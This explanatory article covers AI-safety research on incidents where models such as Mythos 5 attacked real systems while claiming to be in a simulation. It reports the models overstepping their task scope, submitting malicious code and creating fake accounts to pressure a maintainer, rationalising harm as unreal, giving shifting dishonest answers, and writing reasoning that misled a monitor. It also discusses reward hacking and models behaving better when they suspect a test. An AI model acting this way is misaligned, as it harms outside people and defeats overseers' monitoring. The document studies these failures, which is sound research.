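Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated only three results, about 1%, that way in its reasoning. At one point it wrote that a website's defences seemed like those of the real internet. At the next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

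The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias, because the copies hadn't read a prompt saying that the setting was a simulation. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 99 to 1, and then sees one realistic result that is ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds fall to 9.9 to 1, so the model should still be 91% sure that it is in a simulation.

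But a second independent sign of the same strength makes the odds about even, and a third lowers the probability of a simulation to 9%. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, and it could stay confident only by supposing that the simulation could reproduce every such sign. It did write of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". A model that assumes this can't treat anything it sees as evidence against the simulation.

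The research model is easier to excuse because it ran many tests to find out whether the internet was real, and some results did look artificial, such as implausibly fast replies. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Its reasoning treated 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy of the model treated 66% as real. When Anthropic later asked whether it had judged the evidence for and against the internet being real unequally, it always at least partly agreed that it had.

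Mythos 5's answers also changed in ways that the evidence doesn't explain. Anthropic paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in about 15%. Presenting the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read raised the rate from 13% to 27%.

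Sometimes the model gave a small chance that it would do real harm. When Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, it switched to complete certainty that it would do no real harm in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% or less when challenged. Even a 5% chance would not have justified the attack, because going ahead would make sense only if harming a real victim were less than 20 times as bad as leaving an exercise unfinished.

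### A wrong belief or a wrong aim

One explanation of the incidents is that the model learned in training to expect targets of this kind to be exercises, and kept expecting this after a distribution shift had made it false. If so, it would have left the systems alone had it known they were real. The other explanation is that training disposed the model to finish its task whatever it believed about the target, and that its remarks about simulations were excuses or by-products.

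If every target in training is a practice machine, a model that attacks only practice machines and a model that attacks anything in its way will behave the same way and earn the same rewards, so training alone can't separate them.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

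This is called *goal misgeneralization*: an agent's abilities carry over to a new setting, but it pursues the wrong goal there. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent could earn it in training by learning either "get the coin" or "go right". Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues described similar failures in other kinds of system, including a language model. The examples in its prompt included questions about the value of any unknown quantities before the sum was worked out. The model then generated a needless question even when nothing was unknown. Shah and colleagues stressed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one.

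More recent work has looked at faulty rewards. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored, and a model that succeeds at it may learn to cross other boundaries too. Anthropic tested this with a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated platform, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. A tendency to finish a task by any means could therefore come from rewards that failed to discourage it or from rewards that taught it, and only the first is goal misgeneralization in the original sense.

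### Changing what the models had reason to believe

Researchers can correct a language model's beliefs by telling it facts, which they can't do with a CoinRun agent. Correcting a wrong belief should stop the attacks if that belief caused them, but should make little difference if the cause was a wrong aim. Anthropic edited the records of three incidents and let the models continue from there, with these results.

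| Model | What Anthropic added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Wrote that they might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | Never went ahead by the original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated substitute |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | Stopped in 100% of reruns, up from 5.5% |
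| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Went on in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Went on in 23%, mostly just reading pages |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Stopped completely |

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a wrong belief, in this case about permission. It identified the company as real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. Its reasoning included doubts about this assumption in only 1.5% of reruns. Teaching such a model to tell real systems from simulated ones would not have helped, because it had already made that distinction correctly.

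The research model's behaviour also depended on its beliefs, and it didn't keep going under all conditions. When Anthropic offered it a way to give up without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. Without that offer, it rarely stopped on its own. Its decision to stop in the original incident was lucky, since only 5.5% of reruns from the same point stopped within ten actions. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about a third of runs would still be going after 200 actions.

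Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It continued after acknowledging that the systems might be real, which suggests a wrong aim, but an unambiguous statement that they were real mostly deterred it, which suggests a wrong belief. Perhaps it treated any remaining chance of a simulation as permission to continue.

Habit also seems to matter. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Neither a fixed belief about the setting nor a fixed indifference to instructions would change so quickly.

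### Replays of the British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident in July 2026. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access in its test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations.

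In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic still found severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The fake accounts don't show whether the model believed the maintainer was real, since it might have deceived him in the same way if it had thought he was a character in an exercise.

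In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access, using another program to simulate the results of the model's commands. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the internet was live, that the maintainer was outside the test's scope and that the attack would affect real people.

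When given about four clarifications and asked separately, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers gave it all 16 clarifications and let it resume the task, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. That result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate of continuing were below 89%.

This is strong evidence against the simple form of the wrong-belief explanation, that the model lacked the relevant facts. It had the facts and could state what followed from them. But its own summary recorded that the maintainer was real and still listed the attack as a next step. The clarifications were also in that summary and not in the user's instructions, where the limits of a task normally appear.

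The researchers then added a section that called the maintainer a real third party and told the model not to attack. The model attacked in 3 of 25 replays, down from 25 of 25. A model that cared only about finishing would have ignored this instruction too. Mythos 5 seems to have given considerable weight to a direct prohibition, but very little to a stranger's interests when nobody had explicitly prohibited harming them.

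Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often continued the attack under conditions where they said it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and slight or absent in the others.

A model may also not consider, while it works, whether it could harm real people or systems. In replays where the models attacked, their reasoning mentioned such harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. This resembles the truth default, in which people believe a message because it doesn't occur to them to doubt it. Asking a model directly about harm makes it think about harm, so its answer may not show what was guiding it before it was asked.

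### Beliefs that followed from actions

In the replays, Mythos 5's wrong belief that the maintainer was simulated seems to have resulted from its actions, whereas a belief that explained them should have come first. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with 16 clarifications. The longer it had pursued the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed only the results of Mythos 5's commands. It rated them as evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, neutral in six and evidence for a link in one.

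Mythos 5 gave poor reasons. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use one too. It also argued that a real exercise would never require an attack on an innocent person, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

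Some of these errors look like the result of a prior learned in training. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as evidence that the environment was artificial, although it was 2026. This could easily happen if most of a model's training text came from earlier years. But such a prior can't explain why the number of invalid arguments grew as the attack went on.

Overall, the evidence suggests that Mythos 5 had a strong tendency to continue with its task, and that expecting a simulation made it easier to justify doing so. "Wrong aim" describes this better than "wrong belief", if the aim is to finish the task without breaking any explicit prohibition, rather than to do harm for its own sake. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts about the simulation, using tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the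 environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence, because the translations can include things that aren't in the model's activity.

The model's excuses can mislead other programs as well as the model itself, including detectors that rely on honest input. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning.

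### Where the tendency came from

Anthropic searched its training records for a cause but found no definite one. Many of its training environments are simulations, which it thinks may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. For example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a "sandbox anyway". The environments were in fact simulated, but the model was wrong to conclude that this made its conduct acceptable.

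This behaviour became less common as training progressed, so the rewards probably didn't encourage it on balance. Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces it. Some of its training exercises make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and another without them, then released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake.

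In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This remedy is much like moving the coin in CoinRun, because it adds cases in which finishing the task and behaving properly require different actions. The result doesn't show whether the original fault was a belief or an aim, since the extra training could have changed either.

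### Newer models and awareness of being tested

Later Claude models behave better in simulated versions of these incidents. Anthropic built exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate set of 100 scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

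A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would on the real internet, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In every harmful run of Anthropic's exercises, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the setting was fake, so those runs can't show what it would do if it were convinced that its target was real. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were made up.

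A model may behave better than usual when it suspects that its *conduct* is being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models' reasoning raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between those who credit better training and those who suspect awareness of being tested. Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic's experiment with extra exercises shows that training can reduce at least the biased reasoning.

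When explaining why they held back, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in these scenarios, but it might do so if the obstacles were smaller.
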